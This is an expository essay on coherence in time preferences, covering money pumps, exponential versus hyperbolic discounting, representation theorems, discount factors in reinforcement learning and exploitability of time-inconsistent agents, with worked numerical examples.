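# Coherence constraints on learned agents' preferences over delayed rewards

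## Coherence, money pumps and preferences over delayed rewards

Decision theorists call an agent's preferences coherent when they satisfy a stated set of conditions. The most familiar conditions concern choices among goods or gambles, and a standard argument holds that anyone who violates them can lose money and get nothing in return. Other conditions concern time. One, for example, requires an agent that plans to wait for a larger reward to still prefer waiting when a smaller one comes within reach. These conditions matter for artificial agents because developers now train many such agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and much of the reward arrives some time after the behaviour that earned it.

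### Preference, utility and the money pump

A preference is a ranking of options that shows in an agent's choices. An agent that reliably chooses A when B is available on the same terms prefers A to B. An agent that values both equally is indifferent, so even the smallest improvement to either should make the agent choose that option. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

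A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A representation theorem is a proof that an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing some utility function.

Some preferences cannot be represented by such a function. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a new professor with this cycle over three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 for each of three exchanges, from A to C, from C to B, and from B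 to A. The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts but that leaves it worse off, by its own standards, than if it had refused them all. Accepting the trades is a dominated strategy, meaning that it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

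The professor treats each offer as if no other would follow. Someone who knew the whole sequence could reason backwards from its end. Once they held B, they would pay to get A back, so trading C for B amounts to trading C for A minus the fees. They prefer C, so they keep it. Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the standard pump, and constructs another that works against it. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter first offers to exchange A for A minus a small fee. Accepting ends the dealing. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B, and if the agent refuses again, C. At the last offer the agent would take C over A. One offer earlier it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is then in effect a choice between B and A minus the fee, so the agent pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

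### Rewards with dates

An agent that compares rewards on different dates needs a rate of exchange between them. The discount function D(t) is the weight the agent gives to a reward delayed by t, relative to the same reward now, so a reward of size r after a delay t is worth D(t) × r today. Under exponential discounting, D(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so each step of delay cuts value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0, so value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience suggesting that humans and animals discount hyperbolically.

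| Delay (days) | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Now suppose both agents can choose between 100 points on some day and 107 points the day after. The exponential agent always waits, because 107 × 0.95 is about 101.7. The hyperbolic agent's choice depends on how far off the rewards are. If the 100 points are available today, tomorrow's 107 are worth 97.3, so it takes the 100. If the dates are day 10 and day 11, the 100 points are worth 50 and the 107 points nearly 51, so it prefers to wait.

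### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The hyperbolic agent has not yet contradicted itself. It gave two answers on one day about two different pairs of rewards, and whether it will abandon its plan to wait depends on what it chooses when day 10 comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that much of the earlier literature had run together. With the pair above, they concern the answers to three questions:

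- The near question, on day 0: 100 points today or 107 tomorrow?
- The planning question, on day 0: 100 points on day 10 or 107 on day 11?
- The day-10 question, on day 10: 100 points today or 107 tomorrow?

Stationarity requires an agent to give the same answer to the near question and the planning question, which is asked on the same date but delays both rewards equally. Time invariance requires the same answer to the near question and the day-10 question, which moves the date of choice and both reward dates later by the same amount. Time consistency requires the same answer to the planning question and the day-10 question, which offers the rewards on the same dates but is asked closer to them.

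Any two of these properties imply the third. For a single pair, if the near answer matches both of the others, those two match each other. Halevy proves the general case in the same way. Suppose that on date d an agent is indifferent between x at d + a and y at d + b. By time invariance, on date e it is indifferent between x at e + a and y at e + b. By stationarity, applied on date e, it is still indifferent when the rewards move back to d + a and d + b. So the agent is indifferent between the original rewards on both dates, as time consistency requires. The other two implications follow from similar pairs of steps.

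A hyperbolic curve measured on one date shows that an agent violates stationarity, so it must also violate time invariance or time consistency, but the measurement doesn't show which. An agent that restarts its curve on day 10 is time invariant but not time consistent, because it drops its plan to wait and takes the 100 points. Another agent might keep the weights it gave to calendar dates on day 0. For that agent, a point on day 11 is worth 0.476/0.500, or about 0.952, of a point on day 10, so the 107 points are worth 101.9 and it waits as planned. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows for such agents with a model in which the discount function changes with the agent's age. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also points out that there are several ways to formalise what it means for an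 agent to "use" hyperbolic discounting. This ambiguity doesn't arise with exponential discounting, because an agent that restarts the same exponential curve every day satisfies stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Exponential discounting has a special standing for this reason and because of the axioms behind it.

The distinction makes a large practical difference among people. Halevy had first-year economics students choose between $100 and some amount from $99 to $110 a week later. In week 0 they chose once with the $100 paid immediately and once with it paid in four weeks. In week 4 they chose again with the $100 paid immediately. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, including 15 who gave non-stationary answers in week 0 but kept to their plans in week 4. Another 25 gave stationary answers in week 0 and then departed from them in week 4, so a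 test on a single date would have missed their inconsistency. Only 12 of the 117 fitted the usual explanation, in which the inconsistency comes from a non-stationary discount curve that stays the same over time, and 3 of those 12 leaned towards the immediate payment. These counts treat any difference in the amount at which a student switched to the later payment as real. Ignoring one-dollar differences raises the time-consistent share from 48% to almost 60%.

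Not every change of mind is an inconsistency, either. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, calls preferences time-inconsistent only if they change without new information. His example is a woman who, before going to a bar, wants to sign a contract limiting her to four beers because she knows that after the fourth she will want a fifth. She learns nothing unexpected during the evening. A student who unexpectedly runs out of cash between week 0 and week 4 does have new information, and Halevy suspects that a need for cash explains some of his subjects' reversals.

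Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, raises a related worry about how to describe the options. Someone who likes wine now and then may want a glass tonight but not in ten days, because they have already arranged to drink one the evening before that. Their preference reverses when the date moves, yet they will still agree with the plan when the day comes. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result tacitly assumes separability, meaning that the value of a reward on one date does not depend on what arrives on others. This objection does not invalidate the proof, but it does affect how the result can be applied, because an experimenter who leaves out what the agent has just received, or expects to receive next, may record a reversal where there is none.

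### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. At first the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random, and over many trials training shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

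The designer must also specify how to combine rewards from different steps. The usual objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so rewards are discounted exponentially over steps. The value function gives the total future reward the agent expects from each state, with any discounting the objective uses. The sum from any step equals the immediate reward plus γ times the sum from the next step, so the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation: a state's value equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state.

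Language models first learn to predict text, then learn from examples of questions with good answers, and only later train on reward. In the recipe Lambert describes, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the learned score with an automatic check of the answer. A reward-trained model is a language model that has gone through this reinforcement learning stage. It normally receives one reward for the whole response, and implementations usually set γ = 1, which means no discounting.

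### Ought to be, will be, are

Three different claims travel under the name of coherence, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

Gustafsson defends the normative claim that agents ought to be coherent. His argument is about the structure of an agent's preferences, and it requires only that some possible series of offers would exploit them, even if no exploiter exists. It implies nothing about how any actual agent is built.

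The predictive claim is that training and competition will make agents coherent. Grace (2021) defends a modest version in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that an agent that loses things it values has an incentive to reform, its makers have an incentive to reform it, and coherent rivals may outcompete it. She is responding to an objection she credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has lost nothing they value if they wanted a trip to Paris. Grace replies that an outsider's ability to rationalize behaviour does not make the agent coherent. If the agent's actual preferences conflict, it is still wasting something it cares about, and the incentive remains. She does not claim to know how strong the incentive is, and she observes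 that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of exposure to it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee of it. This caution matters for time preferences because a preference reversal that does not reduce reward during training gives the training procedure nothing to correct.

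Only measurement can settle the descriptive claim that present systems are coherent. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a standard questionnaire of choices between sooner and later money and fitted hyperbolic curves to the answers. The fitted parameter k, which describes how steeply a model discounts, was below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. The models were therefore several times more patient, though their preferences shifted from one context to another. Because the models chose at only one date, k cannot show whether they would keep to a plan.

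### The designer's discount factor and the agent's time preference

The discount factor γ in an agent's training objective is an unreliable guide to the agent's time preference, because designers choose γ for several reasons, many of which have little to do with how much anyone minds waiting. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and is equivalent to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at the next step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) adds that discounting generally reduces the error and noise that distant rewards add to learning. A designer who wants a robot to care about the far future may pick 0.99 because training is unstable at 0.999.

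An agent's own time preference is the pattern in its choices after training. This can differ from the discounting in its training objective, because training may stop well short of the best policy for that objective or because the agent may later face choices unlike any it met in training. The units of time can also differ. A training step for a language model is typically a token (a word or part of one), while a choice between $50 today and $80 next month involves calendar time. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 over the tokens of a response doesn't specify how the model should value money a month from now, and any patience it shows with money may come as much from its pretraining text as from the reward.

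Choices can also mislead in the other direction. An agent that does not mind waiting, but faces a 5% chance at every step that the task will end, ranks rewards exactly as an impatient agent with γ = 0.95 does in a task that never ends. A designer can deliberately separate the learning rule from the resulting behaviour. Fedus and colleagues built an agent that uses ordinary exponential discounting to learn value functions for many time horizons at once, then combines them to act on approximately hyperbolic discounting. This works because the average of γ^(kt) over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + kt), so a suitable blend of exponential curves is hyperbolic.

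## What the representation theorems say about discounting

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem, which concerns risk and does not restrict how an agent values delay. Deriving exponential discounting from it requires further assumptions about time, which several theorists have added in different ways. None of their theorems establishes whether agents should satisfy its axioms or whether trained agents do.

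### Expected utility and whole streams of reward

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Independence: an agent that prefers L to M also prefers a coin flip between L and N to the same flip between M and N.
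- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. It assigns any outcome in between the value p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Any other such function differs only in its zero and unit, as temperature scales do.

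In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an outcome can be anything, including a whole stream of dated rewards. Suppose an agent scores each finite stream by adding up r/(1 + kt) for every reward r at delay t, and ranks lotteries over streams by their average score. This agent discounts hyperbolically and satisfies all four of the theorem's axioms. It would still satisfy them if its score left out every reward on an even-numbered day.

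The axioms also do not connect an agent's preferences on one date with its preferences on another. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can plan to wait, later abandon that plan, and satisfy the axioms on both dates.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates this freedom with an agent that can reach the same state by two routes and then has two ways to continue. Under the four axioms alone, the agent may prefer one continuation after the first route and the other after the second. Such an agent can even count as a reward maximizer. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward for each step can be defined as the change in utility it causes. The rewards then add up to the agent's utility, whatever that is, but calculating them may require a complete memory of the past.

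### Where the constant rate comes from

Exponential discounting follows from two further assumptions. One is that the value of a stream is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a weight D(t) that depends only on the reward's delay t. The other is stationarity, which means that delaying two rewards by the same amount does not change their ranking.

Compare a reward of x after a delay of a with a reward of y after a delay of b. The agent prefers x when D(a)x > D(b)y, or in other words when D(a)/D(b) > y/x. If both rewards move back by s, the condition becomes D(a + s)/D(b + s) > y/x. Whenever these two ratios of weights differ, one can pick rewards so that y/x falls between them, and the agent's ranking of those rewards will flip. Stationarity therefore requires

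D(a + s)/D(b + s) = D(a)/D(b) for every s.

Setting b = 0 and using D(0) = 1 gives D(a + s) = D(a) × D(s). If γ stands for D(1), then D(2) = γ², D(3) = γ³, and in general D(t) = γ^t.

A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.1 fails this test because D(0)/D(1) is 1.10, while D(10)/D(11) is 1.05. If the agent can have 100 points or wait one more day for an amount between 105 and 110 points, it prefers the larger amount when the 100 points are ten days away, but switches to the 100 points when they are available immediately.

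The derivation shows that discounting is exponential but does not determine the discount factor γ. Stationarity holds for an agent with γ = 1, which does not discount, and for one with γ = 1.05, which prefers to receive rewards later. A preference for sooner rewards is a separate assumption, which economists call impatience.

Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that exponential discounting is also the only time-consistent kind for an agent that uses the same discount curve at every date. This agrees with the result from stationarity because reusing the curve makes the agent time invariant, and for a time-invariant agent, stationarity and time consistency are equivalent.

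Tjalling Koopmans started from preferences among streams instead of a formula for valuing them. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) credits his 1960 paper with the first axiomatic development of discounted additive utility. Koopmans also used a stationarity axiom. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe it, two streams with the same opening segment should keep their ranking when that segment changes in the same way for both. Adding a shared first step to two streams delays everything after it by one step, so the axiom extends the condition on single rewards to whole streams.

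### Weights that change with the date

Strotz's result depends on the agent using one curve at every date. Lattimore and Hutter drop that assumption. On date k, their agent gives a weight of d(k, t) to a reward on date t, and it may have a new list of weights each day. They call the agent time consistent if, in every possible environment, the best policy by one day's weights is also the best by any other day's, from the later of the two days onwards. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

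d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

Each day's list must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the first day's list.

Rescaled lists always lead to the same plans, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking. To prove the converse, suppose the agent is offered one reward on date t₁ or another on date t₂, with sizes that make it exactly indifferent on day 1. If its weights for those dates had a different ratio on day k, it would strictly prefer one reward on that day, and a slight change in the sizes would produce a choice that it would make differently on the two days. Applying the argument to successive pairs of dates fixes the whole list up to rescaling.

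An agent can therefore be time consistent with almost any pattern of weights, provided that it fixes each weight to a calendar date. For example, an agent is time consistent if it cares equally about every reward before a fixed date and not at all about later ones. An agent can even look further ahead as it ages, as it does under a time-consistent function in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017). The exponential curve is special only because shifting it by one step multiplies every weight by the same number, so an agent that restarts it daily still meets the theorem's condition.

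An agent that cares equally about the next few steps and not at all about later ones is time inconsistent, because the steps it cares about change as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can stop on any step and collect a reward of 1/2 on the first, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. If the agent considers only the current step and the next, it plans on step 1 to stop on step 2, then on step 2 to stop on step 3, and so on, so it never stops and receives nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 values stopping on the first four steps at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it waits until the third and collects 3/4.

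Inconsistency is not always disastrous. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a moving window, and Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious trouble seems rare, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged like this. They also prove that the agent's loss, judged by its first day's preferences, is limited by the total differences between the lists of weights, so small inconsistencies such as rounding errors in γ do little harm. Larger ones may matter in practice. *Decoupling Time and Risk* reports that its time-consistent method outperformed the time-inconsistent one of Fedus and colleagues.

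An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for this by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take 4 points now, which it values at 8. Otherwise it receives 1 point now and chooses on the next step between 3 points at once and 1 point followed by 3. Under its current weights, the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9 and the sequence 1, 3 is worth only 5. But under its weights on the next step, it will prefer the immediate 3 points, so it should expect a value of 5 if it waits and take the 4 points now.

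Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy such that none of these selves would gain by deviating from it alone, but there may be several. In the stopping problem with a two-step window, the selves could settle on stopping at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones. Lattimore and Hutter give this ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

### A discount that depends on the situation

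So far, the weight of a reward has depended on when it arrives. In reinforcement learning, an agent's state and actions might also affect how much the future matters. Pitis therefore considers preferences over prospects, meaning pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from it. He assumes these preferences don't depend on the date or on how the agent reached the state.

Four of his seven axioms restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's for lotteries over prospects, with asymmetry and negative transitivity doing the work of completeness and transitivity. The others concern sequences of decisions:

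- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies would produce exactly the same course of events from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two ways of continuing the same just before an action as just after it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a value that approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

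From these axioms Pitis derives a recursive formula. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is

R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of that policy from the next state).

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank policies the same way just before an action and just after it. Each ranking can be represented by an expected-utility function, and two such functions for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit. The shift in zero is the reward R(s, a), and the change of unit is the discount Γ(s, a). The proof does not require the change of unit to be the same for every state and action, so the axioms do not imply a fixed γ.

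Pitis uses the Cliff Example to show that the difference matters. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Jumping from the middle path to the low one has a utility of 80 if the agent jumps at once and 70 if it takes one more step on the middle path first. Going down from the high path has a utility of 70 without delay and 60 after one more step.

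Suppose a designer tries to reproduce these utilities with a reward for each move and one discount factor γ. A step along the middle path followed by a prospect worth 80 must be worth 70, so the reward for that step is 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The first reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, so over an endless walk the middle path is worth exactly 10 points more than the high path for every γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30. The designer's agent will therefore prefer the middle path, although the intended utilities put the high path 50 points ahead.

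A discount that varies with the move removes the problem. Pitis gives one set of values that reproduces all the intended utilities:

| Move | Reward | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |

Staying on the high path, for example, is worth 25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 50. The example shows that an agent can satisfy all seven axioms while discounting steeply in one place and gently in another, so observing two different discount rates is not enough to conclude that an agent is inconsistent. Because Pitis stipulated the utilities, the example is not evidence that people or trained agents have such preferences.

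The multiplier can exceed 1. Suppose that when the agent tries to stay on the high path, it trips half the time and slides down to the middle one, from which it can secure a prospect worth 80. If the multiplier for staying high is 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay there satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The sum of rewards would grow without limit if the agent never tripped, but the chance of that is zero. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived a similar formula with multipliers of at most 1, because they assumed that every conceivable sequence of steps has a utility within fixed bounds. Pitis objects that agents don't need to value impossible sequences. A chess program, for example, doesn't have to evaluate a game in which one player makes the same opening move forever.

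A fixed discount factor can still produce the right behaviour. Pitis proves that, given an optimal policy for the original preferences and any γ in [0, 1), some rewards keep that policy optimal and leave each state's best achievable value unchanged. These rewards may misvalue only inferior prospects, as they do the two upper paths of the cliff. The result also means that someone who sees an agent's optimal policy but doesn't know its rewards can't work out its discount factor, because the same behaviour fits both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

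### Multipliers and plain sums

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach nearly the same formula as Pitis by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It requires an agent to rank possible futures from a state the same way whatever path led there. A step followed by some future is then worth r + m × (the value of that future), where the reward r and the positive multiplier m may both depend on the step.

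To get rid of the multiplier, they replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. It allows the shared past to change even when the futures being compared are only branches of larger lotteries. One consequence shows what this involves. Let t be a step and τ something that could follow it. Under additivity, an agent is indifferent between these two coin flips:

- heads, t and then τ; tails, nothing
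- heads, t alone; tails, τ alone

Both flips give t and τ a probability of one half each, but τ comes one step later in the first. If the agent is indifferent between them, then r + m × u(τ) = r + u(τ), so m must be 1. Additivity therefore yields the plain sum of rewards used in many reinforcement learning problems, because it requires the agent to be indifferent to delay itself.

Bowling and colleagues cover both cases with one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding a step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. They use lotteries to express strength of preference without assuming a utility function. An agent prefers A to B as much as it prefers C to D when it is indifferent between a coin flip over A and D and a coin flip over B and C. Given von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, temporal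 γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) may instead take any non-negative value.

| Condition added to expected utility | Value of a step followed by a future | What one step of delay does to the gap between two futures |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r + m × future, with m above 0 | Shrinks, preserves or widens it, depending on the step |
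| Temporal γ-indifference | r + γ × future, with γ from 0 to 1 | Shrinks or preserves it, depending on the step |
| Stationarity, with weights that depend only on delay | r + γ × future, with one γ throughout | Changes it by the same proportion every time |
| Additivity | r + future | Preserves it |

Of these conditions, only additivity fixes γ, at 1. Under the others, γ depends on the agent's preferences, so two agents can satisfy the same axioms with very different degrees of patience.

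### Combining parties with different discount rates

An agent may have to serve several people, or pursue several objectives, with different discount rates. Even if each discount function is exponential, their average is not. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 weighted equally, a reward keeps 70% of its value over the first step of delay, 76% of the remaining value over the second and 81% over the third, rising towards 90% after that. An agent that applies this average afresh at every step will therefore reverse some of its plans.

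Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, works through a case that he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. At each step an agent either works or plays. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent adds the two values together:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
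| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans, even though each objective is consistent on its own.

Pitis proves that changing the weights on work and play won't solve the general problem. He requires the parties and the group to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and dynamic consistency. He also requires that the group be indifferent whenever every party is, be able to combine any set of such preferences, and let every party count. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the group's value must be a weighted sum of the parties' values, with the same weights in every state.

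When one party is indifferent between two prospects and the other is not, the group's preference between them depends entirely on the party with a preference, so the group has to discount as that party does. Such prospects can be found for either party, so the group would need both discount factors at once. No rule can therefore meet the requirements unless the parties discount alike. Pitis notes that the closest earlier results come from economics and concern streams of consumption.

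His solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. In the Procrastinator's Peril, one step of play leaves play with a weight of 0.5 and work with 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. The drawback is that the reward for playing depends on what the agent did before, though the agent only needs to remember one extra number for each objective.

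### Which assumptions are about time

The shape of the discount function comes from four assumptions: rewards on different dates are separable, the past doesn't affect preferences, delaying all rewards by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, and today's preferences agree with tomorrow's. These are separate from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which are also controversial, but mostly over their treatment of risk.

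An agent that ignores the past cannot have some goals that look reasonable. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it will choose whichever number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. This preference violates temporal γ-indifference. They suggest including the earlier reward in the state, which is close to what Pitis does with his weights. Whether an agent violates memorylessness therefore depends partly on how much the observer includes in the state.

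Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, disputes that coherence must link preferences at different dates. He sets a weaker standard, which requires an agent to reject certain losses, to accept anything at least as good as what it already accepts, and to accept suitable combinations of acceptable gambles. For any fixed delay, a positive discount function only rescales rewards, so hyperbolic discounting meets this standard. Wheeler regards the reversal that it produces between near and distant pairs of rewards as coherent "within each temporal frame". He is right by his own standard, but his conditions don't involve comparing preferences across frames, where a conflict would appear. His argument shows that hyperbolic discounting is incoherent only if one accepts an axiom that connects different times. A separate argument would be needed to show that an agent without such an axiom can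 be exploited.

Pitis relies on dynamic consistency in both papers, but he also argues against it over long periods. A perfectly consistent plan always follows the first day's preferences, even when later preferences differ. He thinks the present generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' wishes forever, and proposes a compromise he calls historical discounting, in which later weights gradually replace the first day's.

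He tests it on a version of the work-and-play problem in which the agent's taste shifts, over ten steps, towards playing only now and then. If the first planner keeps full control, the agent plays once and then works forever, which that planner values at 3.200. If the agent follows only its current preferences at each step, it plays for five steps and every tenth step after that, which the first planner values at 2.635. With a setting of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means full control, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. The first planner values that at 3.198, only 0.002 less than under full control, even though later preferences eventually take over.

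## Whether inconsistent time preferences can be exploited

An agent that abandons its plans as rewards get closer can lose money to someone who trades with it both before and after its preferences change. Gustafsson's money pumps do not cover this case because he holds an agent's preferences constant throughout each series of offers. Whether the trader succeeds depends on what the agent foresees about its own future preferences and on who else is willing to trade with it.

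### A pump built from two dates

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day and always measures delay from the current day. It values an amount A that is D days away at A/(1 + D). The agent holds a claim to 60 points on day 10, and a trader holds a claim to 100 points on day 12.

| Date of choice | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5.45 | 7.69 |
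| Day 8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Day 9 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Day 10 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

On day 0 the trader offers to exchange the claims for an immediate fee of 1 point. The exchange is worth 2.24 points to the agent, so it accepts. On day 10 the trader offers the 60 points back for another point. The agent prefers 59 points now to a claim it values at 33.3, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 60 points it started with, but has paid 2 points it would have kept by refusing both offers.

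The trader could have charged up to 2.24 points on day 0 and up to 26.7 on day 10. But it can complete only one round of trades with each pair of claims, because the agent's ranking flips on day 8 and doesn't flip back. The dean in Gustafsson's example, by contrast, can sell the professor the same three contracts repeatedly.

An exponential agent never pays for both exchanges, because any further delay before day 10 multiplies the values of both claims by the same number. Its preference therefore depends only on how 60 compares with 100γ². If γ is 0.9, it values the claims at 20.9 and 28.2 on day 0 and at 60 and 81 on day 10, so it pays for the first exchange and refuses to reverse it. If γ is 0.7, it prefers the 60 points on both dates and refuses the first exchange. A hyperbolic agent also avoids paying twice if it keeps the weights it gave to calendar dates on day 0. On day 10 it values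 the later claim at 100 × 11/13, or 84.6 points, so it keeps that claim.

The pump also requires a trader who offers both exchanges and has judged the agent correctly. If the agent actually discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, it keeps the claim to 100 points, which the trader has sold for 61 points.

Whether the agent can be exploited also depends on its preferences being over dated rewards, regardless of how it obtained them. An agent that cared about whole histories might rank "60 points, after paying twice for them" below "100 points, after paying once", and keep the 100. Gustafsson objects to distinguishing outcomes by their histories without restriction, because if any difference in history could make two outcomes distinct, no sequence of choices would count as inconsistent. He treats outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other, and he denies that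 having once turned something down makes such a preference rational.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Now suppose the agent knows on day 0 that the trader will make both offers. It has three plans to compare, which it values on day 0 as follows:

| Plan | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|
| Keep the 60 points | 5.45 |
| Pay 1 point for the 100 and keep them | 6.69 |
| Pay 1 point for the 100, then 1 more to return to the 60 | 4.36 |

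*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) defines three ways of dealing with preferences that will change. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best today and chooses afresh at the next decision. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account when choosing today's action. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best today and carries it out even if its preferences change.

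The naive agent chooses the plan worth 6.69, expecting to refuse the second offer, and then accepts it. Knowing the whole schedule of offers did not help, because the agent mispredicted its own behaviour. Gustafsson says that a convincing money pump must not rely on information the agent lacks, since anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. Here the trader knows the agent's day-10 preferences and the agent does not, so one could attribute the loss to the agent's poor self-knowledge rather than to irrational preferences.

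The sophisticated agent foresees that it would pay to get the 60 points back. The first exchange would therefore lead to the plan worth 4.36, so it refuses and keeps the 60. It loses nothing to the trader, but it does not get the 100 points that it prefers on day 0. It would pay up to 2.24 points for a contract that gave it the 100 and prevented it from exchanging them later. Laibson writes in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that hyperbolic discounting gives consumers a motive to constrain their own future choices.

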